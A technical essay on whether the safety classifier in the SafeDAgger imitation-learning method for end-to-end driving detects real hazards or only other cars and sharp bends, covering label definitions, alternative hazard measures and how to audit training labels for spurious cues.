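# Testing whether a learned safety classifier for driving detects hazards or only other cars and sharp bends

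## The safety classifier and the observation about cars and curves

In end-to-end driving, a single neural network, the driving network, turns camera images into steering and braking, without the separate modules for perception, mapping and route planning that a conventional self-driving system contains. One way to limit the harm from its mistakes is to monitor it with a second, much smaller network, the safety classifier. The classifier takes as input the driving network's internal features, which are the numbers that network computes on the way from image to steering angle, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" for every frame. When the output is "unsafe", control passes to the reference driver, which is either a human or a rule-based program.

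A classifier trained on labelled examples can fit its labels for reasons that its designers did not intend. If most of the trouble in the training data happened near other cars, a network that detected only cars would often agree with the labels without detecting trouble itself. Zhang and Cho (2016) reported something close to this in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, which introduced a training method called SafeDAgger. They looked at twenty frames sorted by the method's safety classifier and remarked that its output seemed to depend on the presence of other cars and the entry to a sharp curve. How concerning this is depends on what they had trained the classifier to predict.

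### Learning to drive by copying

Imitation learning trains a controller from demonstrations, so nobody has to write down what good driving is. A computer records each camera frame and the reference driver's action, and training adjusts the driving network until its actions are close to the recorded ones. Pomerleau's ALVINN learned to steer this way in the late 1980s with a single hidden layer. Later systems use deeper convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image, but are trained in much the same way.

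The weakness comes from recording a competent driver, who stays near the middle of the lane. The recordings therefore contain few images from the edge of the road and few examples of steering back. Once the driving network makes a small error, the next image differs slightly from anything in training, so the next action is slightly less reliable, and the car drifts further into states that the reference driver never visited.

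*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how a network's mistakes can compound. If a network errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the states that the reference driver visits, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps under its own control can reach $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the network could err at every step of a thousand-step run, which lasts about half a minute at the 30 control steps per second of Zhang and Cho's simulator. This is a worst-case bound, but some problems attain it.

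The effect appeared in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues trained a steering controller on laps driven by a human expert on a track that floats in space. Adding more laps did not improve the controller, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The program trained to imitate it often got stuck against an obstacle, a position absent from its training data.

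Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The first round is ordinary imitation. In each later round, the learned controller drives, so the run includes states that its own errors produce, and the reference driver supplies the action it would have taken in each state. Training then starts again on these pairs and all the earlier data. The number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, provided that a single wrong action never leads to more than a fixed number of further mistakes. After fifteen rounds of one lap each, the controller never fell off the floating track.

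### What SafeDAgger adds

DAgger needs the reference driver to give an action for every state it collects, which is easy for a program but very demanding for a person. Zhang and Cho point out that the work tires a human operator quickly, and that people label badly because they must say how they would steer a car that does not respond to their steering. Zhang's later doctoral thesis, *End-to-end Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), adds that a half-trained network driving on a real road can do serious damage.

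SafeDAgger puts the safety classifier between the two drivers. The classifier predicts whether the driving network's action is about to differ from the reference driver's, and it does so without consulting the reference driver. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The reference driver collects a first set of frames, and the driving network learns from them by ordinary imitation.
2. The reference driver collects a further set, and the safety classifier learns from both sets to tell frames where the two drivers agree from frames where they differ.
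3. The car drives with the classifier as a switch: the driving network steers on "safe", the reference driver on "unsafe".
4. Only the frames flagged "unsafe" go into the training data, with the reference driver's actions attached.
5. Both networks train again on the enlarged data, and the procedure returns to step 3.

Zhang and Cho ran up to three such rounds, adding 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 frames. For comparison, they ran the original DAgger, which collected as many as 390,000 frames per round, queried the reference driver on every one, and then randomly selected as many for training as the classifier-based method had added. In the last round, DAgger made 39 times as many queries for the same amount of training data. The saving depends on the classifier flagging useful frames. Those frames are also used to retrain the classifier, so the kinds of frames it tends to flag can affect what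 it learns next.

The experiments used TORCS, an open-source car racing simulator, with road surfaces repainted to resemble multi-lane highways. Seven tracks were used for training and three for testing. Each training track had 40 other cars, all controlled by the same rule-based program that acted as the reference driver. This program had direct access to positions, headings, speeds and distances. Zhang gives its rule in full: when the car ahead in the same lane comes within a set distance, the program moves to the left lane if it is free, otherwise to the right lane if that is free, and otherwise slows down. Each car had its own random top speed, so overtaking was frequent.

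The driving network had none of that information. Its input was one colour image of 160 by 72 pixels from a front-facing camera. Five convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers, turned this image into a steering angle between −1 and 1 and a yes-or-no decision to brake. The safety classifier took the output of the fifth convolutional layer and passed it through two hidden layers to produce a binary output. It had no camera input of its own, so it could respond only to information already present in the driving network's features.

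The fifth layer's features certainly contained information about other cars. During training, the driving network had to produce ten outputs besides steering and braking. Six concerned traffic: whether there was a car ahead in the left lane, the same lane and the right lane, and how far away each one was. The other four were whether there was a lane on either side, the car's position in its lane and its angle to the lane. Zhang and Cho included these extra targets because the network drove better with them, but they also pushed the fifth layer towards features from which a small network can easily detect a car. Road curvature was not a target, but the network needs some information about a bend in the same features to steer through it. Other cars and bends, the two properties in the twenty-frame remark, are therefore among the easiest things for this classifier to detect, whether or not they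 are what it should detect.

### The label

The classifier's training labels come from a comparison between two steering angles. Write $u$ for the driving network's steering angle on a given frame and $u^*$ for the reference driver's steering angle at the same moment. In this notation Zhang and Cho define the deviation

$$d = (u - u^*)^2$$

and the label

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } d > \tau, \end{cases}$$

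where 0 means unsafe, 1 means safe and $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. They computed the deviation from the steering angle alone and left the brake out. The threshold was 0.0025, a squared difference, so a frame became "unsafe" when the two steering angles lay more than 0.05 apart on the scale from −1 to 1. This is the deviation label.

With that threshold, 77.70% of the training examples counted as safe after the supervised stage. Zhang and Cho picked 0.0025 so that roughly a fifth of the examples would count as unsafe. They did not derive it from how large a steering error a car can survive, and the label does not take into account crashes, near misses or departures from the road.

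Later work on the same family of methods uses more literal and accurate descriptions than "safety". *LazyDAgger* (2021) calls the classifier an "action discrepancy classifier", and *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether the learner's action will fall within a set distance of the expert's.

### The driving results

In the test, each version of the system drove up to three laps on each of the three unseen tracks, once without traffic and once with it. A run ended when the car left the track. Zhang and Cho recorded completed laps, damage from bumping into other cars, and steering error.

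The driving network from the supervised stage did poorly alone, and more supervised data did not fix this. When the safety classifier could switch control to the reference driver, the same network "works perfectly", in the authors' words. The reference driver had control 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it. Its share of the time fell over three rounds of SafeDAgger, after which the driving network completed its laps without help. A variant in which the classifier predicted the deviation one second ahead showed a similar trend.

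These are good results for a switch, although "perfectly" covers at most nine laps in each condition. They are weaker evidence about what triggers the switch. A classifier that raised an alarm only near cars and at sharp bends would hand control there to a driver with full knowledge of the road, and could well have produced the same clean laps. Needless handovers would not worsen any of the three measures. Zhang raises this risk in the thesis, noting that a classifier might pass control to the human most of the time and defeat the purpose of teaching a network to drive.

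An empty track has no other cars, so the 7.11% must come from something else, and the classifier cannot be only a car detector. Adding traffic raised the share by 3.7 percentage points, an increase of about half. This increase is what one would expect if the classifier reacts to cars as such, but it fits equally well if traffic makes the driving network steer worse and the classifier correctly detects that.

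### Twenty frames

In an appendix to the 2016 paper, Zhang and Cho print twenty camera frames in order of the classifier's output, ten rated safe and ten rated unsafe. The classifier was fitted to the driving network as it stood right after the supervised stage, before any round of SafeDAgger. They comment on the frames in a single sentence, which begins "It seems" and names two criteria for the classifier "at this point", "the existence of other cars" and "entering a sharp curve".

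The observation is modest, and the evidence would not support a stronger one. Zhang and Cho do not explain how they chose the twenty frames from the tens of thousands available. They did not count, over a large sample, how often an alarm coincided with a car or a bend, or how often a car or a bend appeared without an alarm. Even if all ten unsafe frames showed one or the other and were drawn at random, the true share among all alarms could be as low as about 74% at the usual 95% confidence. They also did not repeat the exercise after later rounds, when both networks had changed.

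A larger sample of the same kind would also not show whether the classifier recognises difficulty or only cars and bends. On ordinary tracks, cars and bends turn up where steering is difficult, so classifiers using either criterion will sort most frames alike. Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, split the "unsafe" class of a similar system by type of manoeuvre, and their measure of the network's weakness stayed close to zero on straights but reached 0.85 in fast right turns. Telling the two kinds of classifier apart requires frames with a car or bend but no danger, or with danger but no car or bend. Zhang and Cho built no such frames. Their slides for a talk on SafeDAgger list real-world evaluation and the use of temporal information as future work, but not a test of the two criteria.

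The omission is easier to understand given the paper's argument that a safety classifier should be easier to train than a driving network. According to the main text, the classifier may "simply learn to distinguish between a crowded road and an empty road" and let the driving network drive on the empty one. The paper presents this as an advantage because the classifier only has to find a simple boundary between safe and unsafe states, while the driving network has to learn a complex mapping from images to controls. This is sound as an argument about learning, but it assumes that crowding and danger go together on the roads where the classifier will work. That assumption fails when the driving network has a fault on a quiet road, or when traffic is heavy but orderly.

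The paper codes safe and unsafe frames inconsistently, which matters to anyone reproducing the observation. The equation assigns 0 to unsafe frames and 1 to safe ones, and the algorithm follows this coding by collecting the frames where the classifier returns 0. The appendix reverses the codes, with "safe (0)" and "unsafe (1)". The number printed on each frame is the probability that the classifier returns 1, so a high number means safe under the equation's coding but unsafe under the appendix's. This ambiguity doesn't affect the observation about cars and curves, because the two groups of frames are also labeled in words.

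The published conference version, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2017), does not resolve this. It keeps the equation and, consistent with it, plots the reference driver's share of control as the percentage of outputs equal to 0. Zhang and Cho moved the sample frames to supplementary material, so the main text omits the two-criteria remark but keeps the sentence about crowded and empty roads. Zhang's thesis restores the frames, the remark and the reversed codes, and adds no further test. *LazyDAgger* uses 1 for unsafe throughout. Reversing the codes makes a classifier that ranks frames well appear to rank them backwards.

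### Cue, label and hazard

A cue is a visible property of the frame, such as another car or a sharp bend. The label is what the classifier learned to predict, here a steering difference of more than 0.05. A hazard is a state in which harm is likely if the driving network keeps control, and it must be defined independently of the classifier and its labels. SafeDAgger uses "unsafe" to refer to the label, but readers can easily take it to mean a hazard.

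A dangerous frame can be labeled "safe", and a harmless one "unsafe". If the driving network stays in its lane behind a stopped car and fails to brake, while the reference driver would stay in the lane and brake hard, their steering angles agree. The label ignores braking, so the frame is labeled "safe" a moment before a collision. If a slow car has a free lane on each side, and the network starts to pass on the right where the reference driver's rule is to pass on the left, the steering differs widely and the frame is labeled "unsafe", though nobody is in danger. Zhang notes in the thesis that any information useful for judging safety, such as distances to surrounding objects, could replace the steering difference, but he used only steering.

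The label is also limited by the quality of the reference driver. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports a diagnostic run in the CARLA driving simulator in which an expert program called PDM-Lite took over from a learned driver upon a collision. For the moments before each takeover, the experimenters simulated what the expert would have done from the same state. The expert's plans led to a predicted collision 43.2% of the time in the last 20 frames before takeover, 29.6% in the last 40 frames, and 0.47% after takeover. These percentages do not describe ordinary driving, because the sample consists of states on the way to a crash and the collisions are predictions from a simplified motion model. But they show that a learned driver can agree with its reference driver and still be heading for an accident, in the states where a warning matters most.

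Other proxies for danger have the same gap. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) adds to SafeDAgger's rule the condition that several copies of the learner must agree before it can act. This assumes that familiar states are safer, and the paper lists "the conflation of safety and familiarity" among the problems to fix.

Recent monitors train on labels that are closer to actual harm. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attach a linear classifier to the internal features of three current driving networks. They label a frame positive if a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route follows within two seconds. On one of the three networks, the classifier ranks a random positive frame above a random negative one with probability 0.833 (the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance). The best-known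 alternative signal in their comparison, the consistency of successive plans, reaches 0.715. The presence of other cars is still a cue for this label, however, because a collision with another vehicle requires one nearby.

A high score also doesn't show which information produced it. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained a classifier on the internal planning features of VAD, one of the networks Liang and colleagues used, to predict when VAD's planned path would be off by more than 2 metres on average. It reached an AUROC of 0.868. A classifier given only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features gave no statistically detectable improvement. The score of 0.868 is therefore compatible with the internal features holding no warning signal beyond what those three inputs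 provide.

The same caution applies to the twenty frames. Alarms tend to coincide with cars and bends, but this could happen whether the classifier detects hazards, predicts steering differences that have no bearing on harm, or merely detects cars and bends. The last would be spurious reliance, in which the output follows the cue even where the cue carries no information about the hazard. Testing for this requires two comparisons. The first holds the hazard fixed and varies the cue, checking whether, among frames with no hazard, the classifier raises more alarms when another car or a sharp bend is in view. The second holds the cue fixed and varies the hazard, checking whether, among frames with the same cars and bends, the classifier raises more alarms when the hazard is real.

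## Defining the hazard and auditing the training labels

Both comparisons need a source other than the deviation label to mark each frame as hazardous or not. If the label were the only standard, a classifier that relies on cars and sharp bends would count as raising alarms for the right reasons, because both come with steering differences and so help predict the label. Cars and bends may still be poor evidence of harm, and nobody can tell whether they are until harm is defined independently of the label.

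### Why cars and bends predict the deviation label

Other cars predict the "unsafe" label because of the rule the reference driver follows. On an empty road, the rule-based program of Zhang and Cho has no reason to change lane, so the two drivers can differ only in how they follow the road. Behind a slower car, the program pulls out at a set distance, which the driving network can only estimate from its image. Suppose the network starts the same lane change half a second late. At 30 frames per second, this leaves fifteen frames in which the program steers, say, 0.08 to the left while the network steers straight ahead. The squared difference is 0.0064, well above the threshold of 0.0025, so all fifteen frames are labeled "unsafe", even if the gap to the slower car is long enough that nobody is in danger. The two drivers can also disagree about which side to pull out on, because the program's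 choice can depend on a car just alongside that a forward-facing camera doesn't show.

Bends predict the label for a different reason, which is that the same relative steering error is larger in absolute terms when the road requires more steering. Suppose the network's steering is always off by 15% of the required angle. On a nearly straight stretch that needs a steering angle of 0.02, the error is 0.003. In a bend that needs 0.40, it is 0.06. The threshold corresponds to 0.05 steering units, so only the frame in the bend counts as unsafe. With this error, the label changes to unsafe at a required angle of 0.05 / 0.15, or about a third of full steering. The label therefore marks sharp bends, even though the network's relative error is the same everywhere.

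The 15% is an illustration, since Zhang and Cho do not report the error by curvature. Steering errors probably do grow in bends, though, if only because recorded driving contains few of them. The turn-by-turn results of Bicer and colleagues fit this pattern, in that their network looked strongest on straights, which dominated the initial training data. But the measured weakness was also low in slow right turns, between 0.011 and 0.046 over ten rounds, which they attribute to the training track having few such turns. Measured weakness therefore depends partly on what the track contains.

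A different formula would break the link between bends and the label. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, propose an error threshold proportional to the steering required, on the grounds that a small discrepancy matters less when the steering angle is large. A frame then counts as an error when

$$|u - u^*| \ge \alpha\,|u^*|.$$

The 15% error is too large on both stretches of road with $\alpha = 0.1$ and acceptable on both with $\alpha = 0.2$, so the bend no longer affects how it is labelled. However, on a perfectly straight road, where $u^*$ is close to zero, even a trivial wobble counts as an error. The choice of formula therefore partly determines whether sharp bends are a cue for the label, before anyone trains a classifier.

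The deviation label can also mark a dangerous frame as "safe", as it does when the reference driver only brakes for a stopped car. This case is realistic. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows a driving network, trained by imitation, that continues straight ahead without slowing and hits the back of a stopped vehicle. The paper attributes this to the rarity of the critical states before a stop in the training data. A crude car detector would correctly raise an alarm on such a frame, but training on the deviation label would count that alarm as an error. Training on this label can therefore make the classifier suppress correct alarms as well as raise needless ones.

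Judging frames one at a time causes another mismatch. Codevilla and colleagues note that steering errors that vary randomly over time may only make the car oscillate slightly around the right path, whereas a consistent bias in one direction leads to a crash. A network whose steering error alternates between +0.06 and −0.06 exceeds the threshold on every frame, yet the car goes roughly straight. A network that steers 0.04 too far left on every frame never exceeds the threshold, but the car leaves its lane if nothing corrects it.

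Codevilla and colleagues also measured the correlation between steering error and driving quality. They trained a varied set of networks in the CARLA simulator, computed each network's error on recorded driving, and then let it drive. The correlation was weak, and networks with identical error could differ greatly in how well they drove. They tested only steering, in two simple towns. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison on 36 longer routes, with several kinds of infraction as the outcome, and found an even weaker correlation. In its example, a car merges left or right on a freeway. Both moves can have the same error relative to the human driver, even though one is safe and the other hits a vehicle in the next lane. Both studies use a network's average error over a dataset, so they do not measure how often a single frame's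 label is wrong, but they remove the main reason for assuming that a larger deviation means a more dangerous moment.

### A definition that does not use the label

A usable definition of hazard starts from harm and works back to the frame. For a state $s$, write

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\text{harm within } T \text{ seconds} \mid s,\ \text{the driving network keeps control}) \ge p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

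Defining a hazard requires choosing what counts as harm, how far ahead to look ($T$) and how likely the harm must be ($p$). None of these choices involves the reference driver's steering or the classifier's output. Liang and colleagues define their labels this way, with $T$ equal to two seconds. Early in their paper, Zhang and Cho define the reward for a run as 1 if there was no crash and 0 otherwise. This could have served as a definition of harm, but they don't use it in the safety classifier's labels.

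Because hazard is defined on the condition that the driving network keeps control, it depends on both the scene and the network. A tight bend is not a hazard if the network takes it cleanly, but an empty straight road is one if the network mistakes a shadow for the edge of the lane. Hazard values also go out of date, because each round of SafeDAgger changes the driving network, and frames that were hazardous before may no longer be.

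The definition leaves open what to do about accidents that no driver could prevent. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one search method generated 300 simulated trajectories, nine of which ended in a collision. Four of the nine were unavoidable, and the paper attributes the other five to the planner, because braking of at most 7 m/s² would have prevented them. All nine satisfy $h = 1$ shortly before impact. For a classifier that hands over control, it may be more useful to count a state as a hazard only if harm is likely with the driving network in control and unlikely with the reference driver. Most of the near-crash states in *RoG-DAgger* would then count as too late rather than as hazards, because the expert's own plans often led to a predicted collision. Either definition works for testing spurious reliance, as long as the tester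 fixes it beforehand and applies it in the same way to every frame.

### What other labels measure

The deviation label is one of several used to train such classifiers, and each relates differently to other cars and sharp bends.

Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, used a human instructor's judgement of safety to train a safety network for a car in the racing game Assetto Corsa. A person drove the car, deliberately alternating between driving safely and driving on or over the edge of the road. Frames with the car on the road and facing the right way were labelled safe, and all others unsafe. During later trial-and-error training, a controller trained earlier by imitation took over whenever the safety network flagged a state. Accidents per 15,000-frame training period fell from 67 to 47 over the first few periods, and from 44.5 to 23.3 over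 the last and longest stretch.

This label is closer to harm than a steering difference is. The instructor also decides where the unsafe frames occur, so running off the road on straights as often as in bends removes the bend as a cue. But the label describes only where the car is now, so a car that is still on the road but will not make the next bend counts as safe. The label also does not reflect what the driving network is about to do. In these experiments it could not involve other cars, because there were none on the road.

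**Disagreement with a human, in steering or speed.** In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) used the real-traffic label closest to SafeDAgger's. They recorded about 150,000 driving sequences in Switzerland, trained a driving network on a third of them, and compared its predicted steering and speed with the human driver's on new sequences. They labeled a scene "hazardous" if the steering wheel angle or the speed differed by more than a threshold at any point in the next two seconds, and tried thresholds from 5° and 2 km/h up to 10° and 5 km/h. Because speed counts, a scene where the network fails to slow down for a stopped car is correctly labeled hazardous, provided that the human did slow down.

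By this measure, the driving network failed at intersections, in sharp corners, in congested traffic and in urban areas with many pedestrians. Sharp corners and congested traffic match SafeDAgger's two cues, here in a different system and on real roads. The network had no route to follow, so at intersections it could not know whether the driver meant to turn, and Hecker and colleagues attribute some of the failures there to this ambiguity. If the human turns left and the network would have gone straight on, the label is "hazardous", even though both choices may be safe.

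Hecker and colleagues measured their failure predictor by its "safety gain", the reduction in scenes labelled hazardous. With the loosest thresholds and a human driving a quarter of the time, the gain was 154% higher than that of a scheme that handed over at regular intervals. With the tightest thresholds, the advantage was 19%, which they suggest may be because noise in the recorded manoeuvres then has too much influence. But a human drove throughout the recordings, so the network could not have caused a collision, and the study cannot show how many collisions the alarms would have prevented. The researchers also acknowledge that it is often hard to work out why their method flags a scene, and they leave this to future work.

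**Time to collision.** Traffic engineers judge danger by distances and speeds, not by what another driver would have done. Time to collision is how long a vehicle would take to hit the one ahead if both held their speed. It is calculated by dividing the gap between them by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the nine simulated collisions of *Importance Sampling and PCA*, time to collision crossed its alarm threshold an average of 2.24 seconds before impact. Another measure, the braking needed to avoid the crash, crossed its own threshold only 0.23 seconds before impact.

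Time to collision has a finite value only when the car behind is faster. Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, examined 745,540 frames of car-following on a Chinese expressway and found that the follower was not faster than the leader in 51.2% of them. By this measure, all of these frames count as safe, including those in which the follower is accelerating toward the leader.

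**Counterfactual collision risk.** Laughter's alternative is to calculate what would happen if the leader braked now. The leader brakes at a constant rate, while the follower keeps its current acceleration for a fixed reaction time and then brakes too. If the smallest resulting gap is zero or less, the calculation predicts contact. With both cars braking at 6 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, it predicts contact for 14.7% of the frames.

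Whether a frame counts as a hazard depends heavily on the assumed braking rates and reaction time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 12 m/s, 10 metres apart. Their speeds are equal, so time to collision is infinite. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 12 metres, which leaves the follower 22 metres to stop. Braking at the same rate with a one-second reaction time, the follower needs 24 metres and hits the leader. With a half-second reaction time, it needs 18 metres and stops 4 metres short. The label therefore depends on a reaction time that no sensor recorded. Laughter tried 27 combinations of braking rates and reaction time. Among frames rated safe by time to collision, the share with a predicted contact ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%. In a simulation with followers that reacted to the leader's braking, the measure predicted contact in 16.5% of 4,200 trials, but contact occurred in 30.2%,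 because the simulated drivers braked more gently than assumed. The predicted smallest gaps were in roughly the right order (rank correlation 0.59), so the measure is better at ranking frames than at classifying them as hazardous or not.

It has two further limits for this purpose. It covers only the risk of hitting the car in front, not the risks of bends. It also assumes that the following car brakes competently after the reaction time, but the danger may be that the driving network will not brake.

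**Collisions in closed-loop simulation.** In a closed-loop test, the driving network's actions move the car and so affect the next image. A tester can therefore estimate $h(s)$ directly by copying the simulator's state at the frame in question, letting the network drive on for $T$ seconds, repeating this with small variations in what the other cars do, and counting how often harm follows. This estimate doesn't require a reference driver or an assumed reaction time.

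Collisions still have drawbacks as labels. They are rare. Even when a program was searching for failures, there were only nine in 300 trajectories. A yes-or-no collision label also treats a light bump and a violent crash alike. *Scaling Self-Play* reports an average impact speed of 5.27 m/s for one driving network and 1.95 m/s for a version trained differently, a difference that such a label would hide. The number of collisions also depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. Laughter's pilot runs produced no contacts because they used a standard model of a following driver that keeps very large gaps. A drive may also avoid a collision partly by luck. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that networks with good closed-loop scores often fail to predict the movements of surrounding vehicles in time during near-collisions. Counting near misses as well and varying the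 traffic reduce these problems but do not remove them.

Closed-loop tests also show that a good hazard detector would raise more alarms around cars and bends, because real failures in those tests involved both. In *Lao Siji* (2026), a study of a driving network in reconstructed real scenes, left turns had the lowest score of eight scene types. Over three training runs, the final network had 44 at-fault front collisions. Nine of the ten in left turns were with crossing or oncoming traffic, and seven of the twelve in right turns were with standing vehicles. The test therefore has to check whether the classifier can still distinguish dangerous turns from harmless ones.

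The table compares the labels on frames from four situations, two hazardous and two harmless.

| Label | Stopped car ahead, lanes beside it full, network does not brake | Slow car far ahead, network changes lane half a second late | Empty bend, network steers 0.34 instead of 0.40 and stays on the road | Empty bend, network will leave the road within two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, as defined above | yes | no | no | yes |
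| Steering deviation (SafeDAgger) | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe, if the error exceeds 0.05 |
| Instructor's rule (Hilleli and El-Yaniv) | safe | safe | safe | safe until the car reaches the edge |
| Steering or speed differs within two seconds (Hecker and colleagues) | unsafe | unsafe, if the difference passes the threshold | unsafe, if the difference passes the threshold | unsafe |
| Time to collision | unsafe, once it falls below the threshold | safe | no value | no value |
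| Counterfactual risk (Laughter) | unsafe, once ordinary braking would come too late | depends on the assumed values | no value | no value |
| Closed-loop simulation | unsafe | safe | safe | unsafe |

The simulation matches the hazard because the definition describes what the simulation does, and the match holds only as far as the simulator resembles the road. SafeDAgger's label is wrong in three of the four situations. The situations were chosen to show the differences, so this result doesn't estimate the label's error rate on ordinary driving.

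### Auditing the labels

Auditing the training data takes little time and doesn't require access to the classifier. The first step is to mark which frames contain each cue, another car or a sharp bend. SafeDAgger's records already include this information for other cars, in the traffic variables used as extra training targets. Bends are better identified from the track's geometry than from the reference driver's steering, because the driver also steers sharply when changing lanes.

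The next step is to tabulate the cues against the labels. The table below uses 10,000 invented frames, of which 22% are unsafe, close to the proportion in SafeDAgger.

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 60% |
| Cue absent | 400 | 6,600 | 7,000 | 5.7% |
| Total | 2,200 | 7,800 | 10,000 | 22% |

A rule that uses only the cue, labeling a frame "unsafe" whenever it is present, is right on 1,800 + 6,600 frames, an accuracy of 84%. It catches 1,800 of the 2,200 unsafe frames, or 82%, and flags 15% of the safe ones. Labeling every frame "safe" gives an accuracy of 78% and catches no unsafe frames. A safety classifier with an accuracy of 85% on these data would look respectable but would be only one percentage point more accurate than a car detector. The cue-only rule is therefore the baseline for any headline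 figure, much like the simpler classifier that Advani and colleagues compared with their monitor.

AUROC, computed here with the label in place of the hazard, has the same problem, and the table shows why. It is the share of unsafe–safe pairs of frames in which the unsafe frame gets the higher score, with ties counting half. There are 2,200 × 7,800 such pairs, about 17.2 million. In 69% of them only the unsafe frame contains the cue, so a car detector ranks the pair correctly. In 3% only the safe frame contains it, so the detector ranks the pair incorrectly. In the remaining 28%, either both frames contain the cue or neither does, and the detector does no better than chance. Its AUROC is therefore 0.69 + 0.28 / 2, or 0.83. A classifier that also scored every frame with the cue above every frame without it, but ranked 90% of the remaining pairs correctly, would reach 0.94. Someone who saw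 only these overall figures might think both classifiers were useful and one was somewhat better, even though the car detector has learned nothing beyond the cue.

The remedy is to compute AUROC separately for the 3,000 frames with the cue and the 7,000 without it. A classifier that detects only whether the cue is present scores 0.5 in both groups. Scores well above 0.5 mean that the classifier responds to something else related to the label, but this may be a detail of the cue itself, such as the distance of a car or the sharpness of a bend. For example, if near cars bring more steering differences, a classifier that responds to how much of the image a car fills will score above 0.5 among frames with cars. Splitting the frames further by distance or sharpness shows how much of the score depends on these details.

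Frames that the driving network trained on should have their own table. Hecker and colleagues used separate recordings for the driving network and the failure predictor, because a network's errors on its own training data are too small to reflect its real failures. SafeDAgger's safety classifier learns partly from the driving network's training set. Situations in that set that the network has more or less memorised may be labelled "safe" even though it would get similar ones wrong on a new road.

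### Empty cells

A zero may be the most informative entry in the table. Suppose that the 1,200 safe frames with the cue and the 400 unsafe frames without it were missing. In the remaining frames, "unsafe if there is a car" and "unsafe if the two drivers are about to disagree" would always give the same answer. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its errors on the data, and both rules would make the same errors, so the frames could not favour either one. Which rule the classifier learned would depend on other things, such as which is easier to compute from the driving network's features. In SafeDAgger's case, those features had been trained to represent cars.

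A single empty cell creates a narrower version of the same problem. If there are no safe frames with a car, the data contain no evidence that a car can be harmless, and they don't determine how the classifier will behave when it sees a harmless one. The experiments of Hilleli and El-Yaniv are an extreme case. There were no other vehicles on the road, so both cells for the car cue were empty, and neither the training data nor a test on similar data could show how their safety network would respond to a car.

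Labels based on time to collision or counterfactual risk require a vehicle ahead, so they can never mark a frame without one as unsafe. A classifier trained on either label cannot learn about hazards on an empty road, however many kilometres the recordings cover.

Small cells need as much care as empty ones, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. At 30 frames per second, the 400 unsafe frames without the cue amount to 13 seconds of driving, and they might come from three or four incidents on one corner. Counting separate incidents gives a better idea of what the classifier could have learned from the data.

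Neither a full table nor a lopsided one proves whether the classifier learned the right thing. An experiment outside driving shows that the same imbalance can have different effects. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 mathematical ones, where running code is useful. They attached an irrelevant tag to all the factual questions in some training runs and to all the mathematical ones in others, so the tag was equally imbalanced in both cases. A tag that suggested search, learned with the factual questions, raised needless searches on mathematical problems by up to 39 percentage points. Tags that suggested code, learned with the mathematical questions, had no comparable effect on factual questions. During training, the models had become much better at the factual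 task and had hardly improved at the mathematical one, which Yang and colleagues think explains much of the difference.

The explanation may not carry over to a small classifier trained on labelled frames, which differs from a language model trained by reward. The same logic still applies, however. A table of how often each cue occurs with each label can show that a shortcut is available, but the classifier has to be tested to find out whether it uses that shortcut.

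### Three faults that look alike

If a classifier raises alarms at every car and every bend, the cause may be its labels, its data or its training. The alarms look the same in each case, but the fix depends on the cause.

The label may miss the hazard. SafeDAgger's formula, for example, labels the car that fails to brake as safe. More training, or more frames labelled by the same formula, won't correct this, because a classifier that fits the labels perfectly will reproduce the mistake. The label itself has to be improved. An audit can find this fault by using closed-loop simulation to determine whether each frame in a sample is hazardous, then tabulating the results against the labels. The sample should include frames with and without each cue, because a label can be accurate on empty roads and poor in traffic.

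Alternatively, the labels may be correct but the data may never separate the cue from the hazard. If every recorded hazard involved another car and every recorded car was a hazard, a classifier could match flawless labels just by detecting cars. This problem shows up as an empty or nearly empty cell in the table of cue against hazard, which can look quite different from the table of cue against label. For example, late but harmless lane changes add to the count of cars labelled unsafe but not to the count of cars that are dangerous. Giving rare groups of frames more weight in training cannot help when a group has no frames, so someone has to record or construct them.

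In the remaining case, the labels are sound and all four cells are well filled, but the classifier still does not separate dangerous from harmless frames that contain the cue. Its AUROC among those frames is then close to 0.5. The cause may be that its input does not show the difference. SafeDAgger's driving network takes one image at a time, and a single image does not show how fast a gap is closing. Hilleli and El-Yaniv gave their networks two images taken half a second apart, from which closing speed can in principle be estimated. A simple check is to train a second classifier on the simulator's records of distances and speeds. If it separates dangerous from harmless frames among those with cars, and the safety classifier does not, the data contain the necessary information, but the safety classifier either does not receive it or does not use it.

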